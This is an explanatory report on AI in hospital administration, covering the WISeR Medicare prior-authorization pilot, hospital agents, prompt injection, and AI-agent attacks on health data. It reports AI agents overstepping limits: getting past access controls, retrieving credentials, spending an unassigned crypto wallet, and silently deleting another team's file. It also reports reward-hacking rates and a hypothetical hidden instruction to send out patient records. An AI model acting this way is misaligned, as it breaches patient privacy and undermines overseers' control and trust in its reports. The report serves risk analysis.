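Patients send many of their questions through a hospital's online portal. HIT Consultant describes assistants inside the electronic health record (EHR) that read a patient's question and parts of the chart, then draft a reply for a clinician to review, edit and send. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of the hospitals that use AI for these messages get it only from the company that makes their EHR.

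By contrast, 83% of hospitals with a chatbot for patients get it only from other sources, mostly outside companies. A chatbot also answers patients directly, without an employee reading the reply first. It needs a connection to the hospital's records to book visits or discuss test results, but needs no patient data if it only gives opening hours.

A model can read a referral letter, extract the diagnosis and the reason for the referral, and suggest how urgent the case is. A nurse or clerk usually confirms the urgency before the patient joins the queue. An agent could then create the order and offer the patient a time. The serious error is to mark an urgent case as routine, because the letter then waits in a queue where nobody has reason to look at it again.

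A prior authorization request resembles an appeal, except that the hospital makes it before treatment. The software reads the chart and the insurer's criteria, fills in the form and attaches the evidence. Wachter listed writing these requests among the tasks where a mistake does little damage, which seems right as long as an employee checks the form and can resubmit it. A mistake by the insurer can delay treatment for weeks.

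US officials also want patients to have their own AI agents. At a health technology conference in March, the head of US Medicare, Mehmet Oz, asked why the government couldn't begin to introduce "agentic AI for every beneficiary", according to Fierce Healthcare's *At HIMSS26, Dr. Oz, CMS officials push agentic AI adoption* (2026). Such agents might help people choose an insurance plan or a doctor. In a KFF survey cited in the same article, 31% of Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 and over trusted AI at least a fair amount to access medical records and give them personal advice.

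### What hospitals report gaining

Most of the evidence for these systems comes from the people who bought them. Executives told Eliciting Insights that their returns on AI had increased, and hospitals told the American Hospital Association that they had cancelled fewer operations. These reports are useful, but a manager who chose a product has reason to rate it favourably, and few of the figures compare similar hospitals with and without the tool.

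ONC found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79% had monitored or evaluated models after introducing them. The accuracy of a score that predicts missed appointments is fairly simple to test, because the hospital can wait and see who misses one. An AI agent is harder to judge by its results, because it can reach the right result and still have opened records it did not need.

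Mello, a Stanford professor, has studied AI in insurance coverage decisions. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* (2026), she said her team found "real positives alongside the risks". One risk is that a model trained on the decisions of "a bad human system" will repeat them or do worse. The US government began a large practical test of AI in coverage decisions in January.

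### WISeR, the US Medicare pilot

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, is a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington state. It applies to traditional US Medicare, the version that the government runs directly, which had rarely required approval in advance. Under WISeR, doctors need advance approval to be sure that Medicare will pay for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, some spinal surgery, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, hired one technology company for each state to review the requests with the help of AI.

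CMS had reasons to look at these treatments. KFF Health News reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700% in two years, and that government advisers had described one of the spinal procedures as overused. But the pilot requires all providers who offer the treatments to ask permission, even though Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre behind it, said that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse.

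CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out how a request works. The doctor's office sends the contractor the patient's name, date of birth, address and Medicare number, with evidence such as visit notes, scans and treatment history. The contractor should normally answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor can skip the request and treat the patient, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

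The contractors earn money from refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment by starting from the average amount Medicare spends on the treatment in that region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's quality. The American Heart Association has put the contractors' share at 10–20% of the savings. If the average were $1,000 and the share 15%, a refusal would earn the contractor about $150 before the other adjustments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group suing CMS for records of the pilot, found that low quality scores cut the payment by only 5–10%, which would be at most $15 in this example.

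CMS argues that other rules discourage wrongful refusals. A contractor gets one payment per patient for a given treatment, bears the cost of every resubmission, and loses the payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. CMS can also audit contractors or remove them from the pilot. These rules give contractors some reason to avoid wrongful refusals, but the appeals rule works only if people appeal. Howie (2026), in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, reports that 82% of people do not follow through after a first denial in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative. More than three quarters of appealed denials there are overturned.

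#### The delays

The most detailed figures on delays come from the Washington state hospital association's April survey of 16 hospitals, which Senator Maria Cantwell's office presents in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Treatments that patients used to receive within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. At the University of Washington's hospitals, an answer to a prior authorization request took 15–20 days on average, and almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections.

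Cantwell, a Democrat, wants to end the pilot, and the hospitals would benefit from fewer checks on their bills. The report also says approvals at the university's hospitals used to take one to three days. Traditional Medicare had mostly required no permission for these treatments, and the report doesn't explain who was approving them. But CMS's own records support the main complaint. EFF obtained status reports showing that contractors missed the three-day limit for a significant number of requests, one of which went unanswered for 83 days.

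For patients, the delay often meant more pain. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington, could not drive or leave the house because of back pain, and cancelled an anniversary cruise. The contractor reviewing his request refused an injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. In Oklahoma, cattle farmer Bill Curry spent ten hours travelling for an injection that used to take one trip, according to KFF Health News.

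Approval did not always lead to payment. An analysis by WP Intelligence, a service of The Washington Post, found that the companies that pay Medicare's bills had rejected approval numbers issued by the pilot's contractors, according to RISE's *New report*. Some practices were waiting for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A Phoenix pain specialist told KFF Health News in May that Medicare had not yet paid him for nine injections.

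#### The replies of the contractors and CMS

CMS had privately raised some of the same problems in letters to four of the six contractors between January and March. EFF obtained the letters through its lawsuit, and Hanson describes them in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The other two contractors have answered questions from reporters. The approval rates for Texas come from PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

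| State and contractor | Problem or result | Contractor's account |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Arizona, Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Joined about a month late; the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Washington, Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denial that CMS questioned | A pilot brings challenges that test hospitals' existing ways of working |
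| Ohio, Innovaccer | Website still closed after an extended deadline | Had warned CMS before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested |
| Oklahoma, Humata Health | Doctors suspect that AI misread records | Has not heard of any AI hallucinations |
| Texas, Cohere Health | 62% of requests approved at first, 84% after physician review | Most approved requests get an answer the same day |

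Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, told KFF Health News that 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval get an "immediate yes". That figure excludes requests that Humata considers unsupported, so it is not an approval rate for all requests. By contrast, EFF found that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in its first three months in Washington.

Speaking for CMS, Sutton told KFF Health News that the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care" and that the payment backlogs were being resolved. Asked about suspected AI errors, he said the agency appreciated feedback and would use it to help doctors understand the process, but his reply did not address whether the software had made mistakes. CMS also planned, from July, to exempt doctors whose requests it nearly always approves.

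#### How much of this was the AI?

Many of the documented failures could have happened with an ordinary computer system, without AI, introduced in six months. The Ohio website opened late, letters in Arizona did not go out, and payment systems rejected valid approval numbers. Virtix's website let only the employee who had submitted a request follow it up, so a case could stall when that person was off sick. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, so the lack of AI there should at first have led to approvals.

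The suspected misreadings of doctors' paperwork are more troubling. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the contractor refused the operation, citing numbness. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Language models make mistakes like these, but so do hurried people, and neither CMS nor the contractors have published the records that would show which was responsible.

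In both cases a clinician should have caught the error, because CMS requires one to review each refusal. Either the clinician missed it or the review did not happen as the rules require. Washington's medical association says some of its doctors doubt that a trained physician is reading the refusals at all. A hospital that relies on an employee to approve an agent's work could have the same problem, since naming a reviewer in the procedure does not prove that anyone compared the text with the chart.

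In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. CMS has said it may add more regions and treatments. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and opponents of WISeR could use the next spending bill to stop it.

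## Could a hospital's own agent overstep its task in the same way?

A hospital's own AI agent could overstep its task, as KFF's comparison with the Australian breach implies, though probably not in the way OpenAI's agent did. OpenAI's agent had access to the open internet and lacked the usual safeguards, while a hospital's agent typically has a few tools and little access beyond them. But it also has a login to patients' records, so it can do harm without breaking into anything.

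### What the two kinds of agent share

Hospital products and research agents often run on the same families of models. The agent in Qualitas Health's Australian clinics runs on Google's Gemini, which anyone can use. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran partly on an internal prototype and partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. So the problem is not limited to unreleased models, although GPT-5.6 Sol was running with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

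People give both kinds of agent a goal in ordinary words, and an instruction such as "appeal this denial" leaves out nearly everything the agent must not do. A billing specialist learns those limits from training and professional rules, and knows that snooping in charts gets people sacked. An agent has to rely on what it learned in training and whatever limits the hospital remembered to write down.

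A hospital's agent may also keep going when something blocks it, as the Medicare agent did. Another OpenAI model did the same in June while looking for health statistics. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this "highly persistent" internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI has not named. The site blocked its first request, but the model eventually found a way past the access controls. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether its actions were "ethical", but it continued. A second AI model graded the answers, marking some wrong and others right, and did not consistently flag how the first model had obtained the data.

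That grading may help to explain the persistence, because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns good grades. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner whom Forlini quotes, sees reason to believe that OpenAI's scoring programs rewarded cheating they did not detect, which would make the same cheating more likely in future. If he is right, a model could already have the habit when a hospital buys it. But he was writing about the Hugging Face agents, and it is unclear how much of the habit remains in products that companies release with more safeguards.

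OpenAI found that those agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had a lot of time and many "reasoning tokens", the units of text a model writes while working out what to do. Hospital tasks can be impossible too. If the patient with the denied knee scan never had physiotherapy, the notes the insurer wants don't exist, and a good agent would report that it can't find them and stop. Hospitals pay for the tokens an agent writes, so they will usually allow fewer than OpenAI's researchers did, which should leave less room for elaborate workarounds.

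### Why a valid login cuts both ways

OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. A hospital's agent may never have had that access, because it usually works through a short list of tools, such as a chart search and a claim form. An agent without a browser or a command line cannot probe a government website. This protection is weaker for an agent that files appeals on insurers' websites, because it needs a browser.

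The login reduces the risk in one respect, because an agent that already has the records it needs has less reason to look for another way in. The agent also works under an account that the hospital created and can close.

But the login also removes the obstacle that protected patients in Australia. The access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare blocked the agents, which protected the data and left a trace that someone could investigate. A hospital's record system will not block an agent from opening a chart that the agent's account covers, and the log entry will look like thousands of others. The agent will also be opening patient-level records instead of tables of totals.

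*Healthcare AI Governance* (Hughes, 2026), an opinion article by a developer of AI products, argues that hospitals' access rules set who may see what. This was enough when the account belonged to a person, whose working hours and clicking speed limited the damage. For an agent, Hughes would also ask what it can change, whether anyone can reverse the change, and how far the change spreads before a person sees it. By this standard, an agent that can only read live records may be less dangerous than one that can write to them. That seems right for the accuracy of the records but is less convincing for privacy, because a hospital can correct a wrong booking but cannot undo the disclosure of a patient's psychiatric history to a stranger.

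### Four different failures

Suppose a hospital's agent sends an insurer notes about the wrong patient. The agent may have searched for evidence where it had no permission to look, or the hospital may have given it far too much access. Someone may have tricked it, or it may have mixed up two people with the same surname. Only one of these causes closely resembles the Australian breach. The hospital cases below are hypothetical.

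#### Pursuing the goal by unauthorised means

A billing agent needs physiotherapy notes from a clinic, but its account cannot open the clinic's records. It finds the clinic's password, which an employee saved in a spreadsheet in a shared folder, and logs in. The insurer pays the claim, and the hospital may regard the task as a success.

Forlini describes a similar case involving money. In a test in June, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment that its task required. The model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the wallet was public, that anyone could steal from it, and that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. A hospital can take little comfort from an agent's ability to recognise a limit if the agent can then justify exceeding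 it.

An agent can also do its task in an unauthorised way without entering any other system. It could write in the appeal that the patient had completed six sessions of physiotherapy when the patient had completed none. A good access system would not detect this, because the agent would have used only the permissions it needed for the job.

#### Using access that was too broad

A hospital might set up a scheduling agent by copying a clerk's account, which can open every chart in the clinic, and ask it to fill cancelled appointments. The agent could then read 2,000 charts, including psychiatric notes, to work out who is likely to come at short notice, and it may fill the appointments well.

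The hospital had given this agent access to every chart it opened, even if nobody there expected it to open so many, so the agent bypassed no controls. A clerk with the same account would have needed weeks to read those charts and would probably have thought it improper, so the excess access did little harm while only people had it. The hospital is mainly at fault for granting that access, and a safer model would only partly fix the problem.

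#### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows someone else's instructions. Suppose a referral letter contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to send the patient's full record to a certain address. A clerk wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent would read it with the rest of the letter. If the agent followed it, the record would go out through a channel that the hospital provided.

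The attack works because a language model receives both its instructions and the data it reads as text. An attacker can type an instruction to the model directly or plant it in data that the system will later read. Researchers call the second method indirect injection. It matters more for hospital administration because few strangers can give a billing agent instructions, but patients, other clinics and insurers can all send it something to read.

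*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agent security in health care, points out that older attacks, such as tampering with a database, can also lead to injection. An intruder who could once only falsify a record may now be able to direct the agent that reads it. The paper also warns that injections written in clinical language can influence treatment decisions or supply invented evidence. A false note that a patient tolerates a certain drug contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands would probably let it through.

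The instruction may be in a picture rather than the text, and people have hidden instructions this way. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a paper on monitoring medical models, cites earlier work on attacks against models that read images in cancer care.

*MPIB* (2026) is a test set for medical prompt injection, with 9,697 clinical cases in four families of scenarios and both direct and indirect attacks. It also includes harmless and borderline cases, without which a model that refused every request would look safe. The researchers compared several AI models as judges and chose one that records the type and severity of harm in each answer. This is more informative for a hospital than a count of how often the model obeyed, which would treat an odd phrase in a summary and a dangerous dose as equal.

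*MPIB* tests single models, but some medical systems use several agents that discuss a case. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a second agent would catch what the first one missed. In earlier studies of such teams, the attack began with one agent or in the discussion, so the other agents still read clean material and could disagree. If every agent in a hospital's system reads the same poisoned referral letter, none of them has a clean copy to compare it with.

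#### Repeating an ordinary error

An insurer changes its rule for follow-up visits, and the agent that assigns a hospital's billing codes misreads the new rule. It puts the wrong code on every follow-up visit, and the hospital sends 3,000 wrong claims before anyone questions the odd payments. Nobody attacked the agent, and it did not exceed its permissions or look for a shortcut.

If one of a hospital's ten coders misread a rule, the hospital would probably notice that person coding the same visit differently from the rest, whereas a single agent is consistent even when it is wrong. As a current example of how the human check disappears, Hughes cites a company that raised $25 million in September for software that reads the chart, assigns the codes and creates the claim with "zero manual human retyping". Of the four failures, this one least resembles the Medicare breach, and it may well be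 the most common in hospitals.

### What tests in simulated health records measure

Researchers have mostly tested whether medical agents can complete their tasks, and much less often whether they stay within them. The usual starting point is MedAgentBench, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It gives an agent a simulated electronic health record system with de-identified records of 100 patients from a Stanford research repository. Each patient's record includes up to five years of laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses and orders.

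*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes how one of them, MedAgentBench, works. Two internal medicine physicians wrote its 300 tasks. In a typical task, the agent has to look up a potassium result, decide whether the patient needs a supplement, calculate the dose and place the order. It does this by sending separate requests to read and write data in FHIR, the standard format that health software uses to exchange records. The agent has eight rounds to finish.

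According to *ClinEnv* (2026), MedAgentBench judges success by the state of the database after the agent acts. This reliably shows whether the agent entered the right order. But reading a chart doesn't change the database, so an agent that also opened several other patients' charts could get the same score as one that did not. Eight rounds also give an agent little chance to show the persistence that OpenAI saw in its agents.

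A second version of MedAgentBench added calculation tools and a memory that stores an instruction after each failure so that the agent can learn from it. Such a memory would be useful in a hospital, but one wrong instruction could cause errors in every later task.

The tests that followed in 2026 are longer and closer to clinical work. *PhysicianBench* (2026) notes that MedAgentBench's 300 tasks come from only ten templates. Its own tasks are long, take place in a similar record system, and include checks on what the agent actually did. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) observes that both tests centre on structured data, such as tables of results, and has agents work on many kinds of raw patient data. *ClinEnv* takes the agent through a case in several stages. These changes make the scores more believable as measures of skill.

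*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review from July, found that most studies of medical agents use public datasets, old records, simulated clinics or limited evaluation by experts. It also warns that test questions can end up in the data on which developers train their models. A high score may then partly reflect memory. To learn how often agents cheat or cross boundaries, a hospital has to use tests that were not designed for medicine.

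### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results, on 1 December 2026. One part of the tracker measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

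Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A scheduling agent would make much the same mistake if it cleared "unused" appointment slots by deleting another clinic's bookings.

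The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean if it held over 10,000 tasks.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Tasks with cheating out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 410 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 800 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 5,090 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 6,280 |

Even 80 cases would be a lot if each involved a patient's record, and a large hospital could give an agent 10,000 billing tasks fairly quickly. The choice of model also matters, since Gemini 4 Neon's rate is ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's.

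The figures are less precise than they look. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which would be 120 to 780 tasks in every 10,000. The best score, 0.8%, would be a single cheat in 125 runs if each scenario had only one variant. Some scenarios must have had more, because 4.1% of 125 is not a whole number, but the number of cheats behind the 0.8% is probably still small.

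### Why the rates do not carry over to hospitals

The 0.8% average may be a poor guide to how often a hospital's agent would cheat, because the 25 scenarios differ and a hospital's agent does a few kinds of task over and over. A model could reach that average by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. An agent whose work resembled that one scenario would then cheat in 2,000 of 10,000 tasks, while an agent with any other job might almost never cheat.

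A scenario that measures cheating has to offer a way to cheat. In many hospital tasks, such as moving a routine appointment to a free slot, an agent would gain little by cheating, which would make the rate of cheating lower in hospitals than in tests. The hospital rate would rise if the agent were given impossible tasks, or if a manager judged it only by the number of denials it overturned.

Small changes in their surroundings can greatly alter how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026) found this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat,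 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheat when working alone.

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The behaviour also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

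These agents were trying to pass automated checks, and insurers use such checks on claims. If several billing agents share a log of successful appeals, one appeal with invented evidence could become a model for the rest. Vaid did not test hospital agents, so this is only a possibility to look for. But the experiments show that the same model can have a low rate when working alone and a very high rate when working alongside other agents. A hospital's shared work queue may resemble the group setting more closely than a single-agent test does.

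Test results also depend on what the testers detect. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI model to read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions. It treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm the successful cheating its tool found, but it still presents its figures as detections and makes no absolute claim about any model. Gray Swan's rates may also leave out undetected cases.

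The rate of cheating in hospitals is therefore unknown, and could be higher or lower than in the tests. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses the more worried view that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of what a model would do when more is at stake. Faisal provides some support for this view, reporting that Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A hospital can therefore reasonably prefer a model that cheats less, without believing that it will cheat exactly 80 times in 10,000.

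Even that preference covers only one kind of failure. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than OpenAI's, but they were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection. Attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, apparently when they had 15 attempts. A hospital whose agent reads letters from strangers might rank the models differently from one whose agent works only on internal data. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in both good relations with them and public concern about their models.

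### Has a hospital's agent already done this?

It is unclear whether a hospital's own agent has ever gained unauthorised access to records. The best-documented cases of agents doing so come from AI companies' internal tests, and public incident collections are poor places to look for a hospital case.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is the larger of two such collections. It holds 3,607 reports from users. An AI model labelled 237 of them as unauthorised access and 49 as misuse of credentials, and nobody has verified the events. The reports come from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers discuss their tools. A hospital billing clerk would be unlikely to post there, and might well break confidentiality rules by doing so. The collection also sorts its reports by type of misbehaviour, so a hospital case would not stand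 out.

The second collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, comes from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests. METR reports that in none of the incidents did an agent effectively disable its monitors or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all "if applied". This is encouraging because it suggests that an agent's misconduct usually leaves a record, but the record helps a hospital only if someone is assigned to check it.

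No hospital case is known, but OpenAI's experience suggests that hospitals would not reliably notice one. By mid-October the company had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, and it generally took months to discover or disclose them. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, staff who study such behaviour and, after the Hugging Face break-in, a strong reason to search, while few hospitals have anything comparable.

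A hospital's agent would also be harder to catch because its login is valid. An EHR's access log works fairly well against a nosy employee, since a nurse who looks up a neighbour has no clinical reason to open the chart. A billing agent has a plausible reason to open almost any chart with a recent bill. The log records the account and the time, but not why the agent opened the chart. To tell whether the agent needed to open it, the hospital would have to compare the agent's full record of actions with its task at that moment.

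## How exposed are health data systems to agents from outside?

An outside agent has no login to a hospital's records, so it needs a software flaw, a stolen password or a supplier with access, all of which are common in health organisations. British and American security agencies reported a wave of attacks by people using AI agents in autumn 2026, although no agency appears to have published a figure for health care. The sector is also slow to notice intruders, as Services Australia was in June.

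### The ways in

Anyone can use a public statistics site to choose a medicine, a state and a year, and a reporting program on the server builds the table. If the program doesn't handle those choices safely, a visitor can type a command where the year should go, and the server will run it. Something like this seems to have happened in June. In the email that Information Age quotes, OpenAI's security team wrote that its model could submit commands through the portal's public page and have the server run them. An intruder who can do that can use the server with whatever permissions the reporting program has.

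A patient portal, where people read their test results and message their doctor, holds patient-level records behind a login. A common flaw is that the portal checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the record belongs to them. Someone who opens result 10482 can then change the number in the request to 10483 and read a stranger's result. An agent can write a short program that tries every number, whereas a person might try a few dozen by hand.

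An intruder can also steal a patient's login. Services Australia reported seven serious data breaches with a malicious or criminal cause in 2022–23 and 82 in 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. In most of them, customers had given someone impersonating the agency their sign-in details for myGov, the government's shared login. A fix to the agency's software would not have prevented these breaches.

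Health organisations also exchange data through interfaces that let one program query another directly. The interface identifies a program by its key, and programmers sometimes leave keys where outsiders can find them, as someone apparently did at the Victorian Agency for Health Information.

These interfaces make organisations depend heavily on each other. On 24 April 2026, two months before the breach, a slowdown at Services Australia stopped clinics from checking patients' identification numbers. MediRecords, which makes software for clinics, reported in *Services Australia System Degradation* (2026) that its users consequently lost access to the national health record, electronic prescribing, and claims to Medicare and the immunisation register. Nobody has linked the slowdown to an attack, but an intruder who disabled that check could presumably cause the same disruption.

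Suppliers hold copies of health data on their own systems. MediSecure, an Australian company that delivered electronic prescriptions, said in 2024 that a ransomware attack had exposed data on about 12.9 million people. The company went into administration. The Department of Home Affairs' evaluation, *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident*, judged that the government had coordinated the response effectively, but the response could not undo the exposure.

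A small provider can also expose data that a government agency issued. An intruder got into an administrative mailbox at Top Health Doctors, a Brisbane clinic group, and the breach may have affected up to 5,500 people. iTnews' *Services Australia vets customer data after Brisbane medical group breach* reports that Services Australia then compared the clinics' data with its own records to find out whose Medicare or Centrelink numbers the intruder might have seen. When a seller offered alleged Centrelink data online, the agency told Cyber Daily that such information sometimes appears because of a breach at another organisation that holds it. Services Australia can't secure those organisations, and it acknowledges in its own plans that it has no legal power to make them share details of a breach.

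Old software makes most of these routes easier. Gallagher counted the statistics portal among the government's older websites, and hospitals often keep systems for many years because replacing them would disrupt care. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers can now find at scale, not from new ways to attack invented by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), attributes the exposure to "tech on the cheap".

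### Why a site that publishes totals still matters

A server that holds no confidential data may still be connected to servers that do. The reporting program often gets its figures from a database on another machine, and its settings may include the password for that database. An intruder who can run commands can read the settings, try the password, and look for other machines that accept connections from the web server but not from the internet. If an administrator has used the same password elsewhere, the intruder may get into those systems too.

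An organisation can block this route by copying finished totals to the public server and allowing no connection back. An intruder could then take everything on that server without getting any patient's data. It isn't publicly known how Services Australia had arranged its systems. The arrangement matters more because OpenAI later reported that the agent had retrieved credentials, which an intruder would need to go further.

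The Prime Minister of Australia said officials had found no sign that the agent took that step, though investigators were still checking other government systems at the time. The network may have been well separated, or the agent may never have tried to go further, because it was looking for a spending figure and the portal was the obvious place to find one. Only the first explanation would be reassuring about the next intruder.

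### A straying agent and a criminal's agent

OpenAI's agent was doing legitimate research and nobody had told it to break in, whereas criminals choose valuable targets and tell their agents to get in. Medical records are valuable, and leaked ones keep their value because patients can't change them, according to Matt Green of the security company Rapid7, quoted in Cyber Daily's *Health check* (2026). He says criminals can also use details of sensitive conditions for extortion.

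Research agents and criminals also differ in what happens after a breach. A research agent has no use for a stolen record once it has its answer, although its developer may still hold a copy. The developer can also search its logs, tell the victim and switch the agent off. A criminal does none of this, and may sell the data or lock the system and demand payment.

A hospital watching its network might not be able to tell an attack from a research project's AI agent. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and use of newly discovered credentials as common signs of an attack by AI agents. OpenAI's agent fits at least part of this description, since it kept trying after it was blocked and retrieved credentials. The FBI adds that attackers may label their traffic with reassuring words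 such as "authorized" or "security-scan". A hospital therefore has to treat such access as hostile until it knows more.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

In its 24 November post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The post is about what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks. Security testers built these programs to attack systems with the owner's permission, and criminals now use them without it. Attackers run them on cheap open models or on commercial models, buying access to the latter from illegal resellers.

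*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, these frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little. The NCSC also says that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. This is good news for hospitals with up-to-date systems, but in old systems a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

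Three weeks earlier, Martin had reported that experts saw AI finding far more software flaws but had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if the autumn's attackers were mostly using known weaknesses. They also suggest that the official assessment was changing quickly.

The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI calls the technology "super intelligence", a term that Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traces to a Trump administration executive order. The term doesn't mean that the attackers have unusually powerful models. Skinner also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks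 involving automated AI tools, but gives no figure.

In its advice, the FBI singles out organisations with self-service portals, applications exposed to the internet, cloud systems and links to suppliers. Most large hospitals have all of these, so the advice is particularly relevant to health care.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures cover all industries. They also count reports rather than attacks, so one break-in at a shared supplier could produce many reports.

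The available figures for health care do not separate AI-assisted attacks from others. Fortified Health Security, which sells security services to hospitals, counted 237 breaches in US health care in 2024 and 502 in 2025, according to Cyber Daily. The US government's public list contains more than 700 breaches for 2024 that each affected at least 500 people, so Fortified must have counted something narrower. Even if its trend is right, its figures end before the autumn of 2026. Nobody outside the security agencies can yet say how much of the recent rise has reached hospitals.

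### How a published total can identify a patient

Aggregate statistics usually protect people's privacy, but comparing two tables that are harmless on their own can reveal private information. In a hypothetical case, a health department publishes how many adults in a small mining town take antidepressants and what the medicines cost. It has a rule against publishing any count below five. Another table on the same site covers only adults under 85.

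| Group | Patients | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 42 | $9,460 |
| Adults under 85 | 41 | $9,120 |
| Difference | 1 | $340 |

Both published counts are far above five, so neither breaks the rule. But subtracting one from the other shows that one person aged 85 or over takes antidepressants, at a cost of $340 a year. If the town has only one resident of that age, other residents could easily identify them.

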